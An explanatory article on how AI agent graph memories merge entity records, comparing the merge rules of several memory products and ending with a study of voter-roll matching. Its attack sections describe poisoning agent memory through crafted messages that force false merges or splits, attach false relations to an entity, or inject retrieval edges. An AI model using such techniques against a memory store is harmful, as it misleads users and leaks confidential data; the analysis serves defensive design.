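# Entity merging in agent memory: errors, attacks and safer merge policies

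## How an agent's memory decides that two mentions are the same thing

Entity merging is when software combines records that appear to describe the same person, organization or thing. AI agents, programs that use a large language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools, do this continually as they fill their long-term memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends, so developers give the agent an outside store where it writes what it learns and reads it back in later sessions. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a memory into four stages: extracting usable units from raw text, storing them, retrieving them in response to a query, and revising them later.

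The simplest memory store is a flat collection of text passages, which the software searches for those that resemble the current question. A graph memory instead has a node for each person, organization or object and an edge for each relation between them. An agent can follow the edges to answer a question that draws on facts from several conversations. This works only if everything about one person is attached to one node, but people rarely use the same name for someone every time.

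A mention is one occurrence of a name or description in a message, document or tool result. A canonical entity is the single stored record to which the system attaches all mentions that it judges to refer to the same thing. Entity resolution is the task of deciding which mentions or records refer to the same real thing. Statisticians, who call it record linkage, have worked on it since the 1940s and 1950s, for censuses, counts of war dead and lists of scientific authors. Names alone are seldom enough to decide. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) cites a study of the medical database MEDLINE in which 15,980 of 15.3 million publications were by "J. Lee" and more than two thirds of all authors shared a name with at least one other author.

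### One message and its candidates

Suppose an agent works for the owner of a small design studio. Its memory has a record of Maya Chen, who works at Northgate Labs, has an email address there, and has agreed on confidential terms for a product launch. In June a colleague writes, "M. Chen at Calder Freight needs the signed contract by Friday." The agent can't tell from this message whether Maya Chen has changed jobs or M. Chen is someone else, such as a Marcus Chen it has never come across.

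In the first step, extraction, a language model picks out the mentions "M. Chen", "Calder Freight" and "the signed contract", gives each a type such as person or organization, and records the relations between them. In the pipeline that *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes, the model also works out who each pronoun refers to and turns "by Friday" into a date. Many systems then apply canonicalization, which replaces variant names or relation labels with one standard form, so that "is with", "works at" and "is employed by" become one relation.

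Next the system looks for stored entities that M. Chen might be. Comparing every record with every other soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, so 10,000 records make almost 50 million pairs. Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution*, review the usual remedy, blocking, which restricts comparison to pairs that are more likely to match. A block might contain everyone with the same surname and first initial, so Maya Chen and M. Chen would be in the same block.

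Blocking already rules out some matches. As Binette and Steorts point out, records in different blocks automatically count as non-matches, and blocking on certain fields assumes that those fields contain no errors. If the studio's memory blocked on employer, the software would never compare Maya Chen of Northgate with M. Chen of Calder, and no later step could correct that. Agent memories often use a similarity search for the same purpose. In *Remembering Through Change* (2026), a model receives a new candidate together with the stored entities most similar to it in text and image, and it can link the candidate only to one of those.

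### Scoring, matching and merging

A match function takes two records and returns whether they agree closely enough to count as one thing. A merge function takes two matching records and returns the combined record. Designers can choose the two functions separately, so a careful match function doesn't guarantee a careful merge function.

Inside most match functions is a score. *Hindsight is 20/20* gives one explicitly. For a mention *m*, the system picks the canonical entity *e* that maximizes

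α · sim_str(*m*, *e*) + β · sim_co(*m*, *e*) + γ · sim_temp(*m*, *e*),

where sim_str measures how alike the names are, sim_co how far the two appear alongside the same other entities, and sim_temp how close together in time the mentions fall. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts.

The example shows how weak this evidence can be. Levenshtein distance, a common measure of name similarity, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Turning "M. Chen" into "Maya Chen" takes three changes, and turning it into "Marcus Chen" takes five. Dividing each count by the length of the longer string in the pair and subtracting the result from one gives similarities of 0.67 for Maya and 0.55 for Marcus. Maya scores higher because her name is shorter, even if the message is about Marcus.

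With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, chosen only for illustration, the total is about 0.49 if M. Chen has no contacts in common with Maya but the user mentioned her recently enough for a time score of 0.9. If one shared contact raises the co-occurrence score from 0 to 0.2, the total becomes 0.55. When the merge threshold (the score at or above which a system combines two records without asking anyone) is 0.5, that one contact is enough to cause a merge. The formula also always picks the best available entity, even if the match is poor, so a system needs another rule for when to create a new one.

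There is a more cautious arrangement. A system can set its merge threshold at 0.6, say, and treat scores from 0.4 up to that point as a review band, in which it keeps the two records apart and flags the pair for a decision by a person or a slower check. Both totals above would land there. Several published designs have no such middle course:

- *Omni-SimpleMem* (2026) combines a similarity of name embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) with a measure of spelling, and merges two entities when the result exceeds a threshold. Its stated purpose is to stop one entity from fragmenting into several nodes.
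- In Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *H-Mem*, the software first normalizes names by comparing words and approximate spellings. It then merges an entity into an existing node if the resulting names match exactly and the types are compatible, and otherwise creates a new node.
- *Remembering Through Change* leaves the judgment to a language model, whose prompt requires exactly one of three actions: link the candidate to a stored entity, add it as new, or skip it as an extraction mistake. A model that is unsure about M. Chen has to choose anyway.

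*MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) allows more outcomes, though for claims rather than people. Its protocol reconciles the memories of several agents. It can insert an incoming claim, merge it with a stored one, relate the two while keeping them separate, record a conflict, or reject the claim. It preserves contradictions for someone to settle later.

Once the match function has returned "yes", the merge function has to handle two employers. It can keep both, keep only the newer, or keep each with a date and a source. The last option preserves provenance, the stored record of who or what supplied a fact, a link or a merge. Yu and colleagues link every entity node to the original memory fragments that mention it, so someone could trace "Calder Freight" to the colleague's email. *Hindsight is 20/20* adds a summary of each entity, which a language model rewrites in the background whenever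 new facts about that entity arrive. Given one node with two employers, the model could reasonably write that Maya Chen moved from Northgate Labs to Calder Freight. If the merge was wrong, this invented job change would hide the conflict from anyone who later read the summary.

### What a wrong decision does

The system can make two kinds of error. A false merge combines records of two different things into one entity, and a false split keeps records of one thing as two or more entities. The table shows the effects of both errors on the same requests.

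| Request to the agent | False merge: M. Chen is Marcus, but the memory attaches him to Maya | False split: M. Chen is Maya, but the memory holds two people |
|---|---|---|
| "What does Maya Chen need this week?" | "The signed contract by Friday." Marcus needs it; Maya does not. | "Nothing." The deadline is on the other node. |
| "Brief me on M. Chen before my call with Calder." | The briefing includes Northgate's confidential terms. | The briefing omits everything the studio knows about her. |
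| "Send M. Chen the contract." | The contract goes to Maya's address at Northgate. | The agent finds no address, and has to ask or guess. |
| "Email Maya Chen the new draft." | The draft may go to Calder, if the merge function kept the newer employer. | The draft goes to the Northgate mailbox that she has left. |

A false split is often the milder error, because an agent tends to stop when information is missing but carry on when it is wrong. The last row is an exception. Zep, which sells a graph memory service, says in *How Graph Creation Works* that it prefers to leave two nodes when identity is unclear, because a wrong merge is hard to undo and a broad search often finds both duplicates anyway.

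Retrieval multiplies the effect of a false merge or a false split. In *Hindsight is 20/20*, every two memories that mention the same canonical entity are directly linked at full weight, and the search favors these links over weaker ones. If twelve memories mention Maya and five mention Marcus, falsely merging the two people creates 60 links between unrelated memories. A false split into groups of the same sizes removes 60 links that should exist. *Omni-SimpleMem* starts its graph search from the entities named in the query and explores a fixed number of steps outward, lowering the score with each step. If a false split gives Maya Chen a second node, that node may be several steps from the first or beyond the search limit.

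Both errors have occurred in a working agent, M3-Agent, which links faces and voices that it takes to belong to the same person. *ICM-Bench* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it and other systems on 1,217 questions about six people who recur through a synthetic video album covering one year. In one clip, two visibly different people talk about a software fault, and M3-Agent assigned both to a single character. Its stored memory has that character addressing itself as Sarah and telling itself that the leak "is finally patched". In another case, most of the agent's identity records tied a man named Li Ming to one identifier, but one record used another.

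M3-Agent still did better overall with face–voice linking, answering 45.4% of the questions correctly compared with 42.9% without it, a difference of about 30 questions. But on the 317 questions that ask for a long-term profile of a person, such as a habit or a role, accuracy was lower with linking (24.3% compared with 27.1%). That gap is only about nine questions, and the test covers one system on artificial video, so it may be noise. But it is what one would expect if wrong links do the most damage when an answer draws on everything stored under a name.

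### Where an attacker can aim, and who can write

So far the errors have been accidents. Someone who wants the agent to go wrong can aim at three points.

An attacker can target the decision to merge by writing text that pushes the score over the threshold or keeps it below. A sentence placing M. Chen of Calder among Maya's old colleagues could lead to a forced merge, which is a false merge that someone causes on purpose. If Maya really has moved to Calder and is M. Chen, an invented middle name or job title could lead to a forced split.

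An attacker can also add false information to a correctly merged entity. For example, the memory correctly has one Maya Chen, and the attacker supplies a false address for her contracts. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack, in which the false relation attaches to the right entity under the same relation label as the true one, but with a different value. Accurate entity resolution helps the attacker here because it puts the false address on the node that a later question will reach.

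The remaining target is retrieval from the merged graph. A graph memory uses its edges to choose which few records the agent reads, so extra edges can move a true but irrelevant record up the ranking and push out one the agent needs. In an example from *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. Another agent adds six edges to the agents' shared memory, and the first agent pays the wrong author, although every record it read was authentic.

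All of this requires some way to write to the memory. Fei and colleagues define a writer as any party whose writes the memory accepts. This includes the user and the other speaker in a conversation that the agent records. When several people share one memory, an ordinary account is enough. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send normal messages and cannot see the graph or its thresholds. The author of a web page, document or email becomes a writer once the agent reads the text and saves something from it. Tools write through the results they return, and other agents write through what they add to a shared store.

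An outside author can get information into an agent's memory without telling the agent to save it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes into memory. An agent may save something because a text tells it to, because its standing instructions are to keep relevant information, because it is condensing a long session, or because it is turning a finished task into a reusable procedure. An agent with such standing instructions could save a line in an email signature giving M. Chen's previous employer, since it looks relevant.

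Some parties can make a structural write, which changes a graph's links, merges or relations directly, without any text that a reader would later see. Fei and colleagues note that several deployed memories accept relations directly from connected programs, while HippoRAG2, a research system, derives all its links from text. The attack surface, meaning the points at which an outsider's input can change what a system does, therefore differs between products even when they use the same match function. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise groups attacks by the attacker's access, which ranges from adding documents to a collection, to only sending queries, to influencing what the agent observes.

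### How merging differs from plain memory poisoning

In plain memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful text into the store, and the agent later retrieves and trusts it. Dash and colleagues count such an attack as successful when the memory contains the attacker's intended instruction or a paraphrase of it. To poison a flat memory, an attacker needs little more than a sentence that resembles the future question.

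Merging can accidentally block crude poisoning in a graph memory, because a false sentence has to pass through several steps before it affects the agent. Luo and colleagues show that it must first become a relation, then attach to the right entity under a relation label that competes with the true one, and finally rank high enough for the agent to read it. In their medical example, a message that bluntly stated the wrong answer failed, and the agent kept giving the right one.

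Merging mentions also makes possible an attack in which no stored sentence is false. "Maya Chen agreed confidential terms" and "M. Chen works at Calder Freight" can both be true of different people. The error is putting them on one node, so a filter that inspects each message for lies or hidden commands won't detect it. A forced merge can also affect any question about either person, whereas a planted sentence mostly affects questions that resemble it.

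A forced merge is also harder to clean up than a planted sentence, which an operator can just delete. Deleting the message that triggered the merge does not by itself separate Maya's facts from Marcus's, and by then the agent may have written new memories about the combined person. To separate them, the operator needs to know which mention each fact came from and what evidence joined the records. If the system did not store this information at the time of the merge, it may be impossible to recover.

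## The merge rules of four memory systems

The software determines how much of a wrong merge an operator can reverse. Four products that developers build into their agents have documentation or code detailed enough to compare. Neo4j Agent Memory comes from the graph database company Neo4j, and Graphiti is the open-source framework under Zep's service. Cognee and Mem0 are memory layers that developers can run themselves or use as a hosted service.

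### Neo4j Agent Memory: a weighted score with a review band

Before version 0.7.0, Neo4j's library looked for duplicates only when a program explicitly added an entity. Storing a message created one node for each distinct spelling of a name. Version 0.7.0, current in December 2026, tries to match every mention in every stored message to an existing entity unless the developer switches this off, so upgrading alone produces fewer nodes and more merges. The rules below apply when developers connect the library to their own database. Neo4j's hosted service resolves entities on its own servers.

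In Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication*, a mention goes through five stages:

1. **Normalize.** The software reduces the name to a comparison key. It lower-cases the name, strips punctuation and drops certain words: "Corp" and similar endings for organizations, titles and generational suffixes for people.
2. **Block.** It fetches stored entities of the same type with the same key. If there are none, it looks for entities that share the beginning of a first or last word, and then for similar name embeddings. It ignores any word group with more than 60 entries, because sharing so common a word means little.
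3. **Score.** It gives each candidate pair a number between 0 and 1.
4. **Band.** At 0.90 or above, it merges the mention into the stored entity. From 0.85 up to 0.90, it creates a new node and joins the two with a pending "same as" edge for someone to review. Below 0.85, it creates a new node and no such edge.
5. **Cluster.** It compares the mentions that matched nothing stored with one another, so that a message introducing both "Acme" and "Acme Corp" doesn't create two nodes.

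Some evidence settles the score at once. An identical key scores 1.0, as does an alias that the developer has declared, and an organization's acronym scores 0.97. Most other pairs get a weighted sum:

score = 0.45 × fuzzy + 0.40 × embedding + 0.15 × context

Here "fuzzy" is the similarity of the two names' spellings, "embedding" is the similarity of their embeddings, and "context" is the similarity of the text around them.

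If two names have a fuzzy score of 0.95 and an embedding score of 0.92, those scores contribute 0.4275 + 0.368 = 0.7955 to the combined score. A context score of 0.70 adds 0.105, which brings the total to 0.9005, and the software merges the records automatically. A context score of 0.60 adds only 0.09, which brings the total to 0.8855, and the pair goes to review. For this pair, a context score of about 0.70 or higher causes a merge, and one below about 0.36 leaves two unconnected nodes.

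The context for a new mention is the message itself, so whoever writes the message can use it to try to force a merge or a split. Their influence is limited because context contributes at most 0.15, so for a merge the names must still supply at least 0.75 of their possible 0.85.

Missing context can also produce a merge. When one kind of evidence is unavailable, the software rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. With no context, the same two names would score 0.7955 / 0.85 = 0.936 and merge, although they would have gone to review with a fairly good context score of 0.60.

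Short names get a penalty. The software measures how varied each key's characters are by calculating its Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each character's share of the key. If either key's entropy is under 2.5 bits, the pair's score drops by 0.25. The weighted sum can't exceed 1, so such a pair scores at most 0.75 and stays separate. The key "m chen" has six different characters, counting the space, and an entropy of 2.58 bits, which is just too high for the penalty to protect Maya. The penalty would protect an "A. Chan", because the repeated *a* lowers the entropy to 2.25 bits. Neo4j lists "Maya Chen" and "M. Chen" as a pair that nobody can resolve from names alone.

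A separate rule covers pairs in which one name begins with the other, such as "Maya" and "Maya Chen". RapidFuzz, the library that compares the spellings, scores every such pair exactly 0.90, which is also the default merge threshold. With that score, the software would have merged "Apple" with "Apple Bank" and "Paris" with "Paris Hilton", so Neo4j replaced the weighted sum for these pairs with a fixed value, 0.92 if the context score is at least 0.60 and 0.88 if it is lower. The penalty for short names doesn't apply to these pairs. A message that mentions only "Maya" will therefore merge into Maya Chen's record or wait for review depending entirely on the surrounding text.

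Neo4j doesn't accept similar name embeddings as support for these merges because, in its measurements, one common embedding model scored "Acme Bank" and "Acme Corp" at 0.76, higher than "Northwind" and "Northwind Logistics" at 0.73. When two new mentions appear in the same message, the text they share doesn't count as support either. Otherwise, a sentence stating that Apple Bank has nothing to do with Apple could cause the two to merge. This safeguard doesn't apply if a writer puts the two names in separate messages, because each name then has its own context.

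The most predictable false merge comes from normalization. Neo4j's example turns "Dr. Ada Lovelace Jr." into "ada lovelace". Suppose Marcus Chen has a son, Marcus Chen Jr., who works for a competitor of Calder Freight. Both names become "marcus chen", the pair scores 1.0, and the son's employer and plans go into the father's record. The software stops scoring when it finds identical keys, before it considers context, so it would merge the two even if told they were father and son. Raising the merge threshold to 0.99 wouldn't prevent this either. Two unrelated people called Marcus Chen would also share a record. Neo4j recommends using stable identifiers and treating broad names as ambiguous, but its exact-match rule requires neither.

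How much an operator can recover depends on how the merge happened. When the software merges a mention automatically, it links the message to the existing entity and adds the new spelling to its aliases, without creating a second node. The software writes its decision and score into the metadata of new nodes, so it doesn't record them there for an automatic merge. The operator would find "Marcus Chen Jr." among the father's aliases and would have to reread the linked messages to work out which facts belong to the father and which to the son.

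A merge that a person approves preserves much more information. The procedure in Neo4j's *Merge a reviewed entity pair* copies most kinds of relation to the surviving node, marks the other node with the survivor's identifier and the time of the merge, and leaves that node and its edges in place. An operator can work backward from the marked node and its edges, but this takes some care because copied links to messages, unlike copied relations between entities, don't carry the identifier of the node they came from. The procedure doesn't copy relation types outside a fixed list, so a developer who has added custom types has to reconcile them separately.

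Merges that nobody checked are therefore the hardest to reverse. Neo4j advises operators to include automatic decisions in their periodic reviews, and treats frequent rejections near the top of the review band as a sign that the merge threshold is too low.

### Graphiti: name checks, then a language model

Graphiti used to call a language model for every entity it resolved, which was expensive and gave variable results. In the November 2025 post *Graphiti Hits 20K Stars! + MCP Server 1.0*, Zep founder Daniel Chalef described a cheaper sequence of steps that calls the model last.

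Graphiti first lower-cases the new name, collapses its spaces and looks for a stored entity whose name, normalized the same way, matches exactly. If it finds one, it treats the two as the same entity. Otherwise it calculates the name's approximate entropy. It sends short or repetitive names, such as a four-letter first name, directly to the language model, because spelling comparisons are unreliable for them.

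For longer names, Graphiti splits each name into overlapping three-character runs and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. It accepts a match above 0.9. For blocking, it uses MinHash, which reduces each set to a short numerical signature, and compares only names whose signatures partly match. Pairs that fail this test go to the model.

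Ignoring punctuation and spaces, "Maya Chen" has six three-character runs and "M. Chen" has three. They share "che" and "hen", so their similarity is 2/7, or 0.29, and the language model decides whether to merge them. Long names that differ in one place score much higher. "Calder Freight Invoice 1041" and "Calder Freight Invoice 1042" share 21 of their 23 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.91. Under the published rule, Graphiti would merge the two invoices without calling the model, although their names differ only in the last digit.

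When the model does decide, the prompt in Zep's published code gives it the new entity, the stored candidates with their summaries or other attributes, the current message and earlier messages. A sender who writes "M. Chen, whom you will remember from Northgate" therefore puts a claim about Chen's identity into that prompt. In Neo4j's formula, the same text could add at most 0.15 to the score.

The prompt provides some protection by ruling out merges of things that are merely related, or that have similar names but are separate instances. The version for a single entity also includes an instruction to return no match when unsure. The version for several entities omits that instruction and calls for an empty answer only if there is no duplicate. Neither version lets the model flag a pair for review.

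Zep's stated preference is to leave two nodes when identity is unclear, but this gives little protection to people with the same name, because the exact-match check runs before the model. The problem is worse when Graphiti processes several messages together. It resolves each message against the stored graph, then compares the results with one another to find duplicates. In a copy of Zep's code from January 2026, this second comparison starts with exact names and doesn't use the messages. Suppose the graph correctly holds two people called Marcus Chen, and the model has matched one message to each. The batch comparison finds two identical names with different identifiers, treats them as duplicates and redirects the second man's new relations to the first.

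The same code also follows chains of matches. If it matches Marcus Chen to M. Chen and M. Chen to Maya Chen, it assigns all three to Maya's node, even though nothing compared Marcus with Maya. An ambiguous name can therefore join two people whose full names would never have matched. According to Zep's notes for version 0.29.0, released in April 2026, the developers narrowed the scope of the deduplication prompts and left the default ingestion settings unchanged.

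Direct writes bypass these checks. Zep doesn't deduplicate nodes by name when a program adds them directly, so two such calls for Maya Chen create two nodes. A program that doesn't keep the identifiers Zep returns can accidentally create duplicate nodes for the same person.

Graphiti keeps data that helps repair a merge. It stores the exact text of each source message or document, which Zep calls an episode, and links entities and facts to the episodes they came from. *Citation Needed* (Chalef, 2026) argues that a merged entity must keep the links of both originals, or the merge silently removes evidence. An operator can use those links to tell which facts to move to a new node.

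However, finding the source does not undo everything that followed from the merge. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as no longer valid. If Marcus's job at Calder is attached to Maya's node, the software may put an end date on her job at Northgate. Deleting the colleague's message later removes the Calder fact if no other episode supports it, but it doesn't restore the Northgate one. According to the page for Chalef's talk, deletion also leaves the names and summaries of shared nodes unchanged, so a sentence about Maya's move to Calder could remain after the message is deleted. An operator would have to correct the date and the summary by hand.

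### Cognee: a clean-up job that deletes the duplicates

Cognee's *Entity Deduplication* describes a separate job that an operator runs over an existing graph. The job embeds each entity's name and groups names whose similarity is at least 0.85. It also groups names that are identical once lower-cased and stripped of everything but letters and digits, so "U.S.A." matches "USA". By default it merges only entities of the same type. It does not compare surrounding text or relations.

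Cognee's demonstration shows how hard it is to choose a threshold for names alone. "NYC" and "New York City" score below 0.85, so the sample script lowers the threshold to 0.6 to match them. On a full graph, a threshold that low would also match many pairs whose names only sound related. In Neo4j's measurements, "Acme Bank" and "Acme Corp" scored well above 0.6, though exact scores vary by embedding model.

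For each group, the job keeps the entity with the most connections, breaking ties by age and then by name. It moves the other entities' relations to the survivor, combines the different descriptions, and deletes the other nodes and their name embeddings. Cognee labels the process "destructive" and tells operators to preview it and make a backup first, but the preview is optional, and a plain call to the function runs the merge.

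The best-connected node isn't necessarily the more accurate record, though keeping it seems sensible because programs may already refer to it. If a writer mentions a false "Maya Chen" alongside many other people and companies, that entity may gain enough relations to survive the merge, and the real Maya's facts would then move to it.

The job also drops any relation that would connect the surviving node to itself. For example, if the graph contains "Marcus Chen reports to Maya Chen" and the job merges Marcus into Maya, it deletes that relation, even though it was the clearest evidence in the graph that they were two people.

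#### How combined tags can widen a search

Cognee lets developers tag entities as members of named sets and use those tags to restrict a search (Cognee, 2026, notes for version 1.6.8, November 12). After a merge, the surviving entity carries every tag that any of the merged entities had. Cognee chose this so that a merge never removes an entity from a set where someone expects to find it.

Say the design studio tags one client's material "northgate" and another's "calder", and lets the agent that answers Calder's questions search only the "calder" set. Maya's node is tagged "northgate" and M. Chen's is tagged "calder". If the job merges them, the surviving node has both tags and the combined description. A search limited to "calder" can then return a node whose description mentions Northgate's confidential terms, even though nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

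This matters only where the tags serve as that boundary. Cognee also has permissions for whole datasets, and the job works on one dataset at a time and requires write access to it. The combined tags therefore don't by themselves give a new user access to a dataset, but they can break a separation that a developer has built inside one. Keeping only the tags that all members share would avoid the leak, but in this example the node would then have no tags and would disappear from both clients' searches.

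Zep's metadata filters create a similar problem without combining any tags. According to the page for Chalef's talk, a search result passes a filter if at least one of its source episodes qualifies. After a false merge, one verified document about Maya could let through an entity that also contains unverified claims about Marcus.

#### Restoring the graph

If the job merges too much, Cognee instructs operators to restore the graph from a backup, raise the threshold and exclude the affected entity types. The restored graph lacks whatever the agent learned after the backup, so the operator has to load that material again. The job logs which entities it merged into which survivor, but the log does not show which relations belonged to each entity before the merge. An optional provenance ledger keeps a marker for each deleted item, which can help an investigator establish what the graph used to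 contain. For stricter matching, Cognee's tuning example sets the threshold to 0.9 and excludes people from merging.

Some merges appear in neither the log nor the ledger because they happen during extraction. When Cognee's demonstration loaded its two sentences about New York together, the language model recognized the abbreviation and extracted a single entity, so the demonstration now loads them separately. The same could happen to Maya and M. Chen in one long document. The system would then have no pair to score or review, and no duplicate to restore. Any memory that uses a language model to extract entities has this earlier merge step, whatever its later rules are.

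### Mem0: from a single threshold to adding facts

Mem0's open-source version used to connect to an outside graph database and match entities using a single similarity threshold. For each end of a new relation, the software compared the name's embedding with those of the stored nodes. If the similarity was at or above the threshold, 0.7 by default, it used the existing node; otherwise it created a new one. No range of scores was set aside for review. Luo and colleagues tested their false-relation attack on Mem0.

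Mem0's documentation includes two examples, one that calls for a higher threshold and one that calls for a lower one. In the first, the software could confuse two long identifiers and attach facts about Project A to Project B. When decoded, both identifiers start with the same label for a type of application and end in different numbers, 237138629 and 20696133. An embedding model gives a lot of weight to the shared label, although a database tells the two apart only by the number. Mem0 recommended a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 for such identifiers.

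In the other example, the developer lowers the threshold to 0.6 so that "Bob works at Google" and "Robert works at Google" end up on one node. Mem0 presents this as the desired result. Bob is a common short form of Robert, but Google could easily employ a Bob and a Robert who are different people, and neither sentence rules this out. The shared employer adds little evidence for the merge, even though it makes the merge feel safer.

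A working agent's memory contains both people and identifiers, but Mem0 applied one threshold to the whole graph. Setting it at 0.95 to keep invoices apart would create duplicate entries for people whose names vary, while setting it at 0.6 to unite nicknames would merge different invoices. Even the default was permissive by Neo4j's measurements, where Acme Bank scored above 0.7 against Acme Corp, as did Northwind against Northwind Logistics. Neo4j lets developers set a separate threshold for each entity type, so they don't have to use the same one for people and invoices.

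In 2026, Mem0 removed graph memory from its open-source version, including about 4,000 lines of code for outside graph databases. According to its migration guide, Mem0 also changed how it stores facts. Previously, one call to a language model extracted possible facts and another decided whether to add, update or delete memories. The new version makes one call and only adds memories. If Maya changes jobs, Mem0 stores the new employer alongside the old one, and the search is supposed to rank the current fact higher.

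Entity matching now has a smaller role. The open-source version keeps a separate collection of the entities in its memories. When a question mentions one of these entities, the software ranks the memories connected to it higher. The software finds candidate memories by meaning alone, so an entity match can reorder them but can't add a memory that this search missed.

Mem0's hosted service still builds a graph. In Mem0's *Graph Memory*, the service stores each distinct entity once and uses embeddings to match different wordings of it. It links each entity to every memory that mentions it, but does not create labeled relations between entities, such as "manages". As in the open-source version, the links affect only how results are ranked.

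A false match does less damage in this design. If Mem0 connects M. Chen with Maya, a question about Maya may bring up "M. Chen works at Calder Freight", but the sentence still has the name that the colleague wrote. Mem0 has not rewritten it as a fact about Maya or put an end date on her job at Northgate. The language model that answers the question may or may not distinguish M. Chen from Maya, so the new design moves part of the identity decision from write time to read time, where the result may differ each time.

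Adding without deleting has drawbacks too, because outdated and false statements stay in the store alongside current ones, and the agent depends on the ranking to separate them. Mem0 reports that the new release raised its score from 71.4 to 91.6 on LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, and from 67.8 to 93.4 on LongMemEval, a similar test. Those gains show that a memory can do well without merging facts as it writes, but Mem0 also redesigned its search in the same release, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from no longer merging.

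### The rules side by side

The table separates Mem0's two designs because a merge means something different in each. "Senders" are people or programs whose text the agent stores.

| System | Evidence for a match | Who can influence it | Review of doubtful pairs | What a false merge destroys | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo4j Agent Memory 0.7.0 | Normalized name, declared aliases, spelling, name embedding, surrounding text | Senders, through names and context; developers, through aliases and thresholds | Yes, from 0.85 up to 0.90 | If automatic, the second person never gets a node. If a reviewer approves it, the old node and its edges remain. | By hand: from the retained node after a reviewed merge, from the messages after an automatic one |
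| Graphiti (post of November 2025, code of January 2026) | Exact name, three-character overlap, then a language model's judgment | Senders, through names and through text that the model reads | No | The line between two people's facts; true facts may get an end date | By hand, from the stored episodes; deleting a message does not restore the facts it ended |
| Cognee 1.6.8 | Name embedding, normalized name, entity type | Senders, through names; operators, through the job's settings | No queue, but an optional preview of the whole job | Duplicate nodes, their embeddings and any relations between them; separation by tag | From a backup |
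| Mem0, former open-source graph | Name embedding against one threshold | Senders, through names; developers, through the threshold | No | The second person never gets a node | By hand, if the developer kept the source text |
| Mem0, 2026 redesign | Entities in the question and in stored memories | Senders, through the names in their text | No | No stored fact; the wrong memories may rank higher | The facts are still separate, so only the link needs correcting |

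## Voter rolls: how often matching records belong to different people

The chance that two records describe the same person depends on their similarity score, how many people share the name, and how many records the software compares, so a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance. US voter rolls are useful for studying this because they are very large and partly public, and researchers have checked some of the matches against Social Security numbers.

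Each state keeps its own list of registered voters, so someone who moves from Ohio to Iowa and registers there may remain on the Ohio list. But two different people can also share a name and a birthdate. Public voter files contain little else that is consistent from state to state, so an official who compares two lists often can't tell whether matching records belong to one person or two.

### Counting coincidences

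Suppose 500 different voters have the same first and last name, and their birthdates are spread evenly over 50 years, or 18,250 days. For any one of them, the chance that another has the same birthdate is under 3%. But 500 people form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 18,250 chance of sharing a birthdate, so we should expect about 124,750 / 18,250 = 6.8 matching pairs. An official who treated every match as one person would make about seven false merges under this name alone, even if the records contained no typing errors or fraud.

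With 1,000 people, there are about four times as many pairs, and the number that match rises to 27. Fashions in names also raise the number, because people who share a name are then more likely to be close in age. If all 500 people were born within the same ten years, about 34 pairs would match.

### Estimating double votes

Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) used this kind of count in *One Person, One Vote* to estimate how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They started with a commercial file of 126 million vote records, each showing that someone had voted under a particular registration. About three million pairs of records had the same first name, last name and birthdate.

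The researchers first removed records likely to contain errors. An improbable 14% of the records had a birthday on the first of a month, which officials sometimes enter when they don't know the real date. In seven states, many voters with the same name and birthdate also shared an address. These were probably fathers and sons wrongly listed with the same birthdate. Without those records, the file had 104 million votes and 763,133 matching pairs.

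For each combination of name and birth year, the researchers then subtracted the matches that chance would produce:

estimated double votes = (matching pairs − all pairs × *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the chance that two different people with that name and birth year have the same birthday. In an invented example, 200 such voters form 19,900 pairs. If *c* is 1/365, the expected number of chance matches is 54.5, so 60 observed matches would suggest between five and six double votes, though the method doesn't identify which of the 60 they are.

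*c* is higher than 1/365 because birthdays are unevenly distributed. More people are born on weekdays than at weekends, women called June are often born in June, and many called Josefina are born on March 19, the name day for Josefina. Allowing for such patterns lowered the estimate of double votes by about a quarter. Changes in the popularity of names over time had an even larger effect. An earlier method by McDonald and Levitt ignored these changes and would have given about 200,000 double votes from the same records, roughly ten times as many.

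Goel and colleagues estimated that 21,724 of the matching pairs were double votes, with a standard error of 1,728. That is about one pair in 35, so in the other 97% two different people had voted. The cleaned file was missing 19.3% of votes, and a pair appears in it only if both of its records do, so they divided their estimate by 0.807 squared. This gave about 33,000 double votes nationally, or one for every 4,000 voters.

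Even that is probably too high, because clerks sometimes record a vote under the wrong registration. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own.

To see how common such mistakes are, auditors compared Philadelphia's poll books from the 2010 election with the electronic voter file in 47 randomly chosen precincts. The electronic file showed a vote for 1% of the registrations that had none in the poll books. The researchers estimated that 1.6 million voters in their 2012 sample had a second registration. If clerks had wrongly marked 1.3% of those second registrations as used, they would have created almost 21,000 false double votes, enough to explain nearly all of the estimated double voting. At Philadelphia's error rate, the national estimate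 would fall from one in 4,000 to about one in 13,000. One city can't establish the national error rate, but the audit suggests that one in 4,000 is more of an upper limit.

### Checking matches against Social Security numbers

The Interstate Crosscheck program pooled states' voter lists and sent each state a list of its registrations that matched one in another state on first name, last name and birthdate. Iowa gave Goel and colleagues its 2012 list of 100,140 pairs, which also showed whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers agreed. Two different people with the same name and birthdate would share those digits only once in 10,000 cases, so if the digits match, both registrations almost certainly belong to the same person. The digits were available for both registrations in 34,900 pairs.

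| Registrations that voters used in 2012 | Pairs with the same digits | Pairs with different digits | Share with the same digits |
|---|---|---|---|
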